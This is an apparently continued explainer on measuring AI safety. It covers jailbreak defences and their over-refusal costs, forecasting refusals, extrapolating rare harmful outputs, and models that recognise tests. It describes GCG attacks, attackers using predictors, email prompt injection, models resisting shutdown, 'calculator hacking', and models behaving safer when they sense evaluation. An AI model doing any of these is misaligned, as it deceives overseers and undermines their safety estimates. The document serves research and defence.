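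Both defences also make models less useful. Lin and colleagues measured accuracy on 541 prompts with specific instructions, such as to write a letter entirely in lower case:

| Model | No defence | Erase-and-check | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 38.1% | 19.3% | 19.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 36.6% | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.6% | 34.4% | 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.2% | 47.2% | 44.0% |

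These losses come from garbled instructions as well as wrong refusals. Lin and colleagues propose rewriting the altered copies into ordinary language before the model answers them, and report that the best version of their method loses only 1 to 4 points. With ten copies, the method increased the running time from 0.7 to 7.7 seconds.

Kumar and colleagues had found that erase-and-check blocked far fewer safe prompts. Its filters passed 97% to 98% of safe prompts when the attacker could add up to 20 tokens at the end. These prompts were short requests written by ChatGPT, such as one to explain supply and demand, and are easy to tell apart from harmful ones. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened versions. This still caught more than 90% of the GCG attacks they tested, in about 0.03 seconds per prompt, but it provides no certificate because the filter may never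 check the version that contains only the original request.

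## Predicting whether a model will refuse a given request

A forecaster can read a message before the quiz model answers it and state a probability, q, that the model will refuse. The forecaster may be a person, a program or the quiz model itself. This kind of predictability concerns single requests, not the rate of failure over many.

### Scoring five predictions

Suppose three people forecast how the quiz model will respond to five messages about question seven.

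| The player asks for | What the model did | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Refused | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| The answer in French | Refused | 80% | 60% | 9% |
| A play in which a quizmaster reads it out | Answered | 60% | 60% | 2% |
| The first letter of the answer | Refused | 40% | 60% | 8% |
| The number of points it is worth | Answered | 30% | 60% | 1% |

The Brier score is the average of (q − y)², where y is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Ana's squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.09, which average 0.17.

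A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the model refuses. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far apart they are. To compute it, a tester groups the forecasts by probability, finds the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of refusals, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of forecasts in its group. Ana's three forecasts above 50% average 77%, and the model refused two of those messages (67%). Her other two average 35%, and the model refused one of those messages (50%). The gaps are 10 and 15 points, so her ECE is 0.12.

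Discrimination is the share of pairs, each with one refused and one answered message, in which the refused message got the higher forecast. Ties count as half. Three refusals and two answers make six pairs, and Ana ordered five of them correctly.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (0 is best) | 0.12 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Discrimination (1 is best, 0.5 is guessing) | 0.83 | 0.5 | 1 |
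| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Ben is perfectly calibrated because he forecasts a 60% chance of refusal for every message and the model refused 60% of them. Cara has the worst Brier score but ranks the messages best. A company could treat any forecast of hers above 5% as a prediction of refusal and be right every time. Past results can be used to correct poor calibration, but Ben's forecasts would all still be identical after rescaling, so the company couldn't use them to distinguish one message from another.

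### Asking the model in advance

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own refusals. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, all of which now have successors. The 300 requests covered ten topics, including weapons, fraud and privacy, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each model made predictions for every request and two paraphrases of it, for a total of 900 predictions per model (1,070 for Llama, which received some extra versions).

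The model first read a request, predicted whether it would refuse, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh context, with no record of its prediction. An automated classifier labelled the response, and partial refusals counted as refusals.

| Model | Correct predictions | Calibration error | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 3.25 |
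| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 2.40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 0.216 | 3.29 |

The last column, d′, measures how well a model's yes-or-no predictions separate the requests it refuses from those it answers. The hit rate is the share of refusals that the model predicted, and the false alarm rate is the share of answered requests that it predicted it would refuse. The function z converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, and d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), which is 0 for a model that guesses. Sonnet 4 has a hit rate of about 98.5% and a false alarm rate of about 9.1%, so its d′ is 2.17 − (−1.34) = 3.51.

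Sonnet 4's error figures imply that it refused about 235 of the 900 requests, so always predicting that it would answer would have been right 74% of the time. The same calculation gives a baseline of about 60% for GPT-5.2. Both models did much better than these baselines.

Like Cara, Llama ranks requests well, but it predicts refusal far too often, whereas Cara's forecasts are far too low. Llama's published figures conflict, so it is unclear how badly it did. Its d′ and bias imply that it refused only about 8% of requests, in which case always predicting an answer would have been right 92% of the time, far more often than Llama's predictions were. Its accuracies on different groups of requests imply that it refused more than a third of them.

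### Where self-prediction fails

Predictions were least accurate on requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. When all three wordings had received the same decision, the Claude models and GPT-5.2 predicted correctly 94% to 100% of the time. When the decisions had split two to one, the Claude models were right 75% to 79% of the time, and GPT-5.2 was right 66% to 69% of the time.

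That fall is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it looks. Someone who always predicted the more common decision for each split request would be right two times in three. GPT-5.2 did about as well, and the Claude models did better. GPT-5.2 also had about twice as many split requests as either Claude model (75, compared with 32 to 38), which lowered its overall accuracy.

Gondil reports that d′ falls by 40% to 75% on split requests, but the comparison is unsound. The group of requests that a model always answered contains no refusals from which to calculate a hit rate. A standard correction for small samples sets that rate to 50%, so the group's d′ reflects only false alarms.

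Another claim is that models rarely refuse a request on some runs and answer it on others, because almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But with one run of each of three wordings, the rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and none of these is in that range. A request that the model refuses half the time would produce a two-to-one split three quarters of the time and look perfectly consistent the other quarter.

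Accuracy also varied with the level of harm. Sonnet 4 mispredicted 20.7% of the "likely harmful" requests at level 4 and 9.0% of the "borderline" ones at level 3. Gondil attributes this difference to the models answering nearly everything at level 3 but refusing just over half of the requests at level 4. Requests about weapons were difficult for every model to predict, with accuracies of 86% to 92%. The Claude models were almost always right about hate speech, while GPT-5.2 was right only 82% of the time.

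Results also depended on what counts as a refusal. When only full refusals counted, Llama's accuracy barely changed, but GPT-5.2's fell from 88.9% to 56.8% because it often declines part of a request and helps with the rest.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A company could accept a model's prediction when its confidence is 5 and send every other request to a human reviewer. Gondil's accuracies imply the following results:

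| Model | Requests sent to review | Share of wrong predictions among them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | About two thirds |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | About two thirds |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | One fifth |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21% | About 6% |

Reviewing only the predictions made with less than full confidence is useful for Sonnet 4.5, because 98.3% of its full-confidence predictions were correct. GPT-5.2 made 80% of its errors with full confidence, so a reviewer would never see them. Llama was more accurate when it was less confident, so most of the reviewer's time would be wasted.

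Even for Sonnet 4.5, the filter finds wrong predictions rather than harmful responses. If a model confidently predicts that it will answer a dangerous request and then does, the prediction is correct and nobody reviews the response. The company would need a separate check on what the model should have done.

Good calibration on refusals also doesn't carry over to other judgements. *RefusalBench* (2025) tested whether models decline questions they cannot answer from the supplied documents. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best-calibrated model, but its calibration error was 0.286, about six times its error in Gondil's test.

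### What an outsider could predict

A model could predict its refusals without any special knowledge of itself, because the wording of a request reveals a lot about whether it will be refused. Gondil reports refusal rates of 0.3% at level 3 and 57% at level 4. These rates fit Sonnet 4's totals if it refused nearly everything at level 5 and almost nothing at levels 1 and 2. If that is right, an outsider who predicted refusal for levels 4 and 5 and an answer for the rest would have been right about 93% of the time, as often as Sonnet 4 itself.

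Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made the comparison with outsiders directly in *Strangers to Themselves*. They tested twelve model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine evaluations of behaviour. One measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The models predicted these rates for different conditions, such as different school subjects, and the researchers calculated the correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 would be perfect and 0 worthless.

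| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' predictions were somewhat informative about how AI assistants behave, but hardly at all about how they differ from one another. Models also made more favorable predictions about themselves. On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

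These correlations look far worse than Gondil's accuracies, though the two are not directly comparable because separating a clearly safe request from a clearly harmful one is easier than ranking similar conditions within one evaluation. Blandfort and Pawar also did not test refusals specifically. The results of both studies are consistent with models relying on general knowledge that any well-informed outsider has.

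Researchers still disagree about whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second to predict the first model's behaviour from the same records, and the first did better. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran a similar test with two small open models and found that the outside model did just as well. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence mixed. For a company that wants forecasts, the dispute matters less than cost, because an outside predictor does not have to run the model.

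### Predictors built from past results

In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) sent an early version of ChatGPT 10,000 questions from Quora, used a program to label the responses, and trained a second program to predict refusal from the question alone. The second program was right on 75.9% of 985 further questions that they had labelled by hand. Controversial names, plural names of social groups and insults predicted refusal, while openings such as "what are" predicted an answer.

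ChatGPT answered roughly 69% of the hand-labelled questions, so the program was only about seven points more accurate than always predicting that ChatGPT would answer. A simpler program that counted words and short phrases scored 73.9%. Prediction was hard partly because swapping one name for another could change whether ChatGPT refused.

Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have tried to turn this kind of work into a research field. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes forecasts by people, by the system itself and by an external program called an assessor. An assessor learns from past results which inputs a model handles well. It can also use information the model lacks, such as whether other models failed on the same task.

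The first results came from *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), which paired 41 models with twelve simple assessors that predicted from a question's text whether the model would answer correctly. Most were close to chance, and the best reached a discrimination of about 0.7. They did worse on a benchmark they had not been trained on. The programme's *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead rates each task on 18 kinds of demand and predicts success from the ratings. According to Microsoft's article on this method, *ADeLe*, the ratings also help explain why a model fails. Nobody has yet shown that similar scales would predict refusals, though Pacchiardi and colleagues say the *PredictaBoard* framework could cover safety tests.

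People are not obviously better at predicting. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a public challenge in which participants barely beat random guessing at whether GPT-4 would answer a question correctly. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a result in which people's ratings of a question's difficulty predicted models' errors well, but people made poor use of difficulty when they tried to spot those errors. Both findings concern correct answers, and people may find refusals easier to predict because most readers can recognise a plainly harmful request.

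Someone with access to the model's internal calculations has more ways to predict refusal. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) trained small programs, called probes, on a model's internal representation of the prompt to warn of refusals and successful jailbreaks before the model had written anything. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a method that needs even less computation. It adds up the probabilities that the response's first token is a word such as "Sorry". If the opening of the response determines whether the model refuses, that sum is close to the probability of refusal.

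### The ceiling on any forecast

Suppose the model refuses a request with probability p and a forecaster states q. With probability p the squared error is (1 − q)², and otherwise it is q². The expected Brier score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster can reduce the second term to zero by stating q = p. The first term depends only on the model.

For the coin model, a forecast of 50% is exactly right, but the first term is still 0.25 and nobody can predict a single response better than by guessing. A better forecaster cannot lower that error, so the company would have to make the model more consistent.

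A tester can find this limit without building a forecaster by running every request twice. Suppose a model always answers 600 requests, always refuses 300, and refuses the other 100 half the time. The two decisions will differ on about 50 of the 1,000 requests. Half that share, 0.025, is the lowest possible Brier score, and the best possible accuracy is 95%. A forecaster who scores 0.03 on this model can improve by only 0.005. Gondil ran each wording only once, so nobody can tell how close Sonnet 4.5's 95.7% came to its own limit.

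A model's consistency limits how accurately anyone can predict its refusals, but a consistent model can still be unpredictable. For example, a model that tosses a coin once for each question and keeps to the result is perfectly consistent, yet nobody can predict better than chance whether it will refuse a question it hasn't answered before.

A forecaster can have high discrimination over a whole test and still be unable to predict which runs of the same task will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) considers a forecaster that is given the exact rate at which an agent fails each task. It gives every run of the same task the same score, so its discrimination between those runs is exactly 0.5, even if it separates easy tasks from hard ones very well. To do better, a forecaster has to use the beginning of the run, and the first word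 may be enough to predict a refusal.

### Whether a predictable model is safer

Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two self-driving cars. One detects pedestrians reliably by day but often misses them at night, while the other performs better overall but fails at random. They argue that the first is safer because its owner can avoid using it at night. By the same reasoning, a company should prefer the rivers model, which gives away an answer only when the answer is a river, to a model that fails on a random 1% of runs.

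*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment with such a guard on four versions of GPT-3. The models had to reformat data, and an assessor rejected any task that it gave the model less than a 1% chance of getting right. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Predictability alone is not enough, as the giveaway model shows, so the programme aims for systems that are both accurate and predictable.

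An attacker can study a model from outside and learn which requests it refuses, as Reuter and Schulze did with ordinary queries and no access to ChatGPT's internals. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that bad actors could use predictors to find weaknesses. They expect the net effect to be positive because researchers can fix the weaknesses before release, but they do not measure this.

An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on whether the attacker or the company uses the predictor first. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidate prompts, of which 10 work every time, and a predictor flags 100 as likely to work, including 5 that do. A prompt chosen at random from all 1,000 has a 1% chance of working, compared with 5% for one chosen from the flagged prompts. If the company has already blocked the flagged prompts, only 5 of the remaining 900 work, and the chance falls to about 0.6%.

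False alarms are a bigger problem for the company than for the attacker. If the predictor also flags 10% of harmless messages, the company must refuse or review that 10%, whereas a false alarm wastes only one of the attacker's attempts. A mediocre predictor can therefore be useful to an attacker even if it is too inaccurate for defense. Assessors also tend to do worse on unfamiliar inputs, which attackers have the most reason to try.

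Unpredictability is a weak defence, although deliberate randomness can make some attacks harder to plan. If a model fails on a random 1% of runs, an attacker has no pattern to learn, but resending the same prompt 100 times gives a 63% chance of at least one success. The rivers model would refuse all 100 attempts once the company had blocked questions about rivers.

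## Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, and users may then send it billions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a flaw that only one prompt in 100 million exposes. A developer who tests a million prompts will probably miss it, but if users send ten billion prompts, about 100 will expose it.

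More testing cannot close this gap, because by the rule of three a developer would need about three billion runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in deployment. Forecasters therefore study the prompts that came closest to failing.

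### Three measures of risk

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at Anthropic, starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows a given behaviour. If that behaviour is a policy violation, the elicitation probability is the failure probability p. The paper defines three measures of risk for a set of n queries.

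Worst-query risk is the highest p among the n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold. Despite its name, it counts dangerous queries, not violations. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one violation when each query is sent once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n).

Suppose the quiz model receives five messages, with failure probabilities of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. The worst-query risk is 0.2. Only one of the five probabilities is above a threshold of 0.1, so the behaviour frequency is 20%. The chance that the model passes on all five messages is 0.9999 × 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.752, so the aggregate risk is 24.8%.

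Aggregate risk can be high when the other two measures are low. If 10,000 messages each have a 0.1% chance of producing a violation, the worst-query risk is 0.1% and no message crosses the threshold, but at least one violation is almost certain. A company worried about a single catastrophic answer should look at aggregate risk. Worst-query risk is more relevant when attackers can find one good prompt and share it.

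### A line through the ten highest scores

All three measures depend on the few queries with the highest p, and a small test probably won't include the worst of them. Jones and colleagues estimate in four steps how high p would go in a larger set.

First, the tester estimates p for each of m test queries, for example by sampling many responses to each one. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, calculating its probability from the model's token probabilities takes much less compute.

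Second, the tester converts each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

This score spreads out small probabilities. A p of 0.0001 has a score of −2.22, a p of 0.001 has −1.93, and a p of 0.5 has 0.37. Any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

Third, the tester takes the ten highest scores and estimates S, the share of all queries that would score at least as high. For the i-th highest of m scores, the estimate is i/(m + 1). Ordinary least squares then gives the line that best fits

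ln S = aψ + b.

Fourth, the tester extends the line. The highest score among n queries should be close to the score that one query in n exceeds, so the tester sets S to 1/n and solves for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. The tester then converts this score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)), which is the forecast of worst-query risk.

Suppose a tester measures p for 1,000 messages to the quiz model, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. Four of them are:

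| Rank | Share of messages scoring at least this high | p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00100 | −1.93 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.00054 | −2.02 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.00021 | −2.13 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.00010 | −2.22 |

If the tester had run each message only once, they would have had at least a 90% chance of seeing no failures. But the scores rise steadily towards the top, and the fitted line is ln S = −8.0ψ − 22.4. For a million messages, ln n is 13.8, so the forecast score is −1.07 and the forecast p is 5.4%.

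| Messages in deployment | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 5.4% |
| 1 billion | 29% |

On this line, every tenfold increase in messages multiplies −ln p by 0.75. A small error in that factor affects the forecast more as the number of messages grows. For a billion messages, a factor of 0.8 would give a forecast of 16%, and a factor of 0.7 would give 44%.

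The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which ln S falls in a straight line at high scores. They support this assumption with an analogy to how models improve during training and with the fit to their data, but they don't prove it.

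The forecasts by Feng and colleagues concerned more attempts at the same prompts. This method instead forecasts what new prompts will do.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each query was to draw one particular harmful sentence from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models from before safety training. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

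For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which assumes that −ln p is log-normal. That baseline depends mostly on ordinary queries, while the line depends only on the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Measure | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
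| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The behaviour frequencies are for a single keyword in the harmful sentence, because the probability of the whole sentence was usually tiny.

The line was better on every measure, but its average error of 1.7 is still a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. For the average error to reach 1.7, the other 28% must have been wrong by a geometric average factor of 3,000 or more. The average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

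The line underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. The rate of underestimation may matter more than the average error to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because an underestimate makes the model look safer than it is.

A smaller experiment measured something closer to what a developer would want to know. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained useful harmful information. The average error in worst-query risk was only 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. These probabilities were probably much higher than those of exact sentences, which leaves less room for large errors. When the worst test query had a p below 0.5 and the worst deployment query had a p above 0.5, the forecast was above 0.5 in 75% of cases.

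None of these experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, but going from a thousand queries to a billion is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but checking this would take millions or billions of queries. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt to the model.

### Estimating a small probability with fewer samples

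The forecast needs an accurate p for each test query, and estimating a small p takes many samples. If a query's p is 0.0001, a tester who samples 500 responses has a 95% chance of seeing no violation.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce this cost. They make an unsafe copy of the model by weakening the internal signal associated with refusal, sample responses from the copy, and correct for the fact that the copy misbehaves more often. Each harmful response counts as

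(probability of this response from the original model) / (probability of this response from the copy),

and each harmless response counts as zero. The average of these weights over all the sampled responses is an estimate of p for the original model.

Suppose the quiz model reveals an answer with probability 0.0001 and the copy does so with probability 0.2. About 100 of 500 responses from the copy will reveal it. If the quiz model is 2,000 times less likely than the copy to give each of those responses, each has a weight of 0.0005. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct probability, 0.0001.

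The copy has to stay close to the original. If it produces harmful responses that the original almost never would, most of them have weights near zero and a few have very large ones, so the estimate varies widely from sample to sample. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the two models' token probabilities, or use the copy to generate only the opening and the original to generate the rest. They choose the mixture that should give the least variable estimates.

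The test used 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark and five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Nobody has checked the smallest estimates, which were as low as five in a trillion. Ten thousand direct samples without a failure only show that the failure probability p is below about 0.03%.

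The method also needs a judge and access to the model's weights, so the developer can use it on a hosted model but a customer cannot. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the queries when they took one response per query at temperature zero. When they took 10,000 responses per query at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the queries. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses, those errors alone would produce a figure of 63%, so false alarms could account for part of the rise.

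In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do without weights by splitting a rare event into several less rare ones. Their program generates random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, and alters them slightly to find worse ones. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth and 30% of the final group exceed the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%. They used as few as 200 responses to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long output.

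Those probabilities apply only to the random prompts. The program builds each prompt from the vocabulary of a second model, and changing that model changed the results considerably. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

### Paraphrases on both sides of the split

Angell and colleagues also tested whether their estimates could predict the risk of new queries. They asked Grok 3, a model from xAI, for 25 paraphrases of each StrongREJECT query. It refused to paraphrase four, which left 309 queries and 7,725 paraphrases.

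The paraphrases alone changed p greatly. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Microsoft's Phi-4 had a p of about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. Angell and colleagues confirmed the general pattern by collecting 100 fresh responses to each of 100 queries. Phi-4 gave at least one harmful response to 5% of the originals and 31% of the worst paraphrases.

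They then split the 7,725 paraphrases at random, with 30% as a test set and 70% standing in for deployment. If F is the share of test queries whose p is at or below a threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is

1 − F^n.

These predictions closely matched the deployment set results. But Angell and colleagues describe a random split and do not mention keeping each query's paraphrases together. With 25 paraphrases per query, the chance that none of a given query's paraphrases landed in the test set is only about 0.01%. The deployment set therefore contained new wordings of requests that the test set almost certainly covered.

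Splitting paraphrases at random could make the predictions look better than they would be for new requests. Suppose three of the 309 requests account for all the highest values of p. A random split puts some wordings of all three in the test set. If the researchers had instead put whole requests on one side or the other, there would be a 34% chance that all three were missing from the test set, and the prediction would then be far too low.

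How much this matters depends on what a company wants to predict. If users will mostly reword requests the company already knows about, a random split is a fair test. Predicting the worst paraphrase is still not trivial, because paraphrases of one request can differ widely in p. A company that wants to learn about new kinds of request should keep all paraphrases of a request on the same side of the split. The formula also gives zero probability to any p higher than the highest in the test. To predict a higher p, a tester would have to extrapolate, as Jones and colleagues do.

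### Rare kinds of prompt and attackers who adapt

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the line method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured how likely each prompt was to make a model begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

They trace the errors to three causes. The first is noise in the ten highest scores, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high and may help explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated only a third of the time. Second, the true curve may bend away from a straight line, in either direction. Third, deployment may contain a rare kind of prompt missing from the test, which always makes the forecast too low.

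The third cause is the most serious because better statistics cannot remove it. Suppose the rivers model, which reveals an answer only when the answer is a river, gets a river question once in 100,000 messages. A test of 1,000 messages has a 99% chance of including no river questions. If so, every score comes from other questions, and a line fitted to those scores contains no information about rivers.

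Schwarzer and Niekum reproduced this with a small model that had to keep a password secret. In their data, 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts would contain none of these attacks 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts would contain at least one 94% of the time. When they drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

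An attacker who adapts creates the same problem deliberately, by searching for prompts unlike those in the test until one works. CAISI's tailored attacks succeeded far more often than existing ones, so a forecast based on known attacks could be much too low. A company can still use a forecast to estimate how many failures to expect from known attacks sent in greater numbers.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model, rather than the forecasting method, to make forecasts more accurate. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a larger deployment set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. The method has worked only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. It has also worked only on kinds of prompt that the training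 included, so it offers little protection against an attack nobody has thought of.

### Changed models and system prompts

A forecast applies to one configuration. The value of p can change for every query if a company updates the model or rewrites its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. Jones and colleagues also varied the system prompt. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast the highest chance that any of them would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned answer, such as resisting being shut down. The average error was 5 percentage points. This result covers only system prompts like the ones they generated.

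Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, directly studied model changes at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next response. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they graded real conversations with the new model in the same way.

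Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the simulation's accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so even a crude forecast would correlate well with the results. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But it gave the closer forecast for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

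The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a form of cheating that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. Changes in what users asked mattered less. If the simulated environment had been perfect, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

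This method cannot detect rare events. The researchers put the limit for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of responses, so misbehaviour just below that rate could still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion responses.

### Models that recognise a test

A forecast can also fail when the prompts are representative and the configuration is unchanged, if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Suppose the quiz model would normally fail 1% of the time but always refuses when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share f of the test prompts, the measured failure rate is

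(1 − f) × 1%.

With f at 20%, the measured rate is 0.8%, which is a small error. With f at 99%, it is 0.01%, a hundred times too low. Collecting more responses does not correct this error, because the extra responses have the same bias. Forecasts from the ten highest scores may be especially vulnerable, because the most extreme prompts are often the easiest to recognise as tests. A model could distort the forecast by recognising only those prompts.

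In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Measurements from 2026 vary widely between models and tests, and many are lower. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the written reasoning of 11 of the 15 models showed signs of awareness in less than 5% of cases under every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that frontier models also very rarely mentioned being tested, but that they likely sometimes noticed without saying so.

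Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for silent awareness of being tested in six open models. At least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test gave no sign that it had recognised a test. Yet a simple measurement of each model's internal activity distinguished test prompts from real users' messages with a score above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. This internal signal had almost no relation to whether the model mentioned a test.

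If a model doesn't mention a test, that is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one. The internal signal is also inconclusive, because benchmark questions differ from ordinary chat in style and subject, and a model could represent those differences without representing the idea of a test.

Heidari and colleagues also describe a case from an Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment. The model had so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator no longer trusted its own results.

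Researchers still dispute whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises evidence on both sides. Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal representation of being tested and found that safety-related behaviour changed, though the size and direction of the change differed between models. Schoen and colleagues added or removed reasoning about being tested and found that the rate of covert actions changed. Knecht and colleagues did the same with open reasoning models, but the models' answers changed little, if at all.

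These results may not conflict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. One model could therefore notice most tests but treat them like any other request, while another could notice few but behave very differently in those. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates a third ability, saying that a prompt is a test, which is what most published rates measure. To correct a forecast, a developer would need to know how much p changes when the model recognises a test, and the rate at which a model mentions being tested does not measure that.

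Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, which removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. Their estimates of evaluation awareness were much closer to those for real use than estimates from traditional tests. But ordinary conversations contain few of the extreme requests that a security tester most needs to study, and writing those requests specially for a test reintroduces the clues.

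## Using the measures in security testing

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to read its staff's email, answer routine messages and forward documents. Anyone can attempt a prompt injection by emailing the agent. Before connecting the agent to real mailboxes, the company needs to know how often such attacks succeed and which ones to defend against first.

### Designing the test

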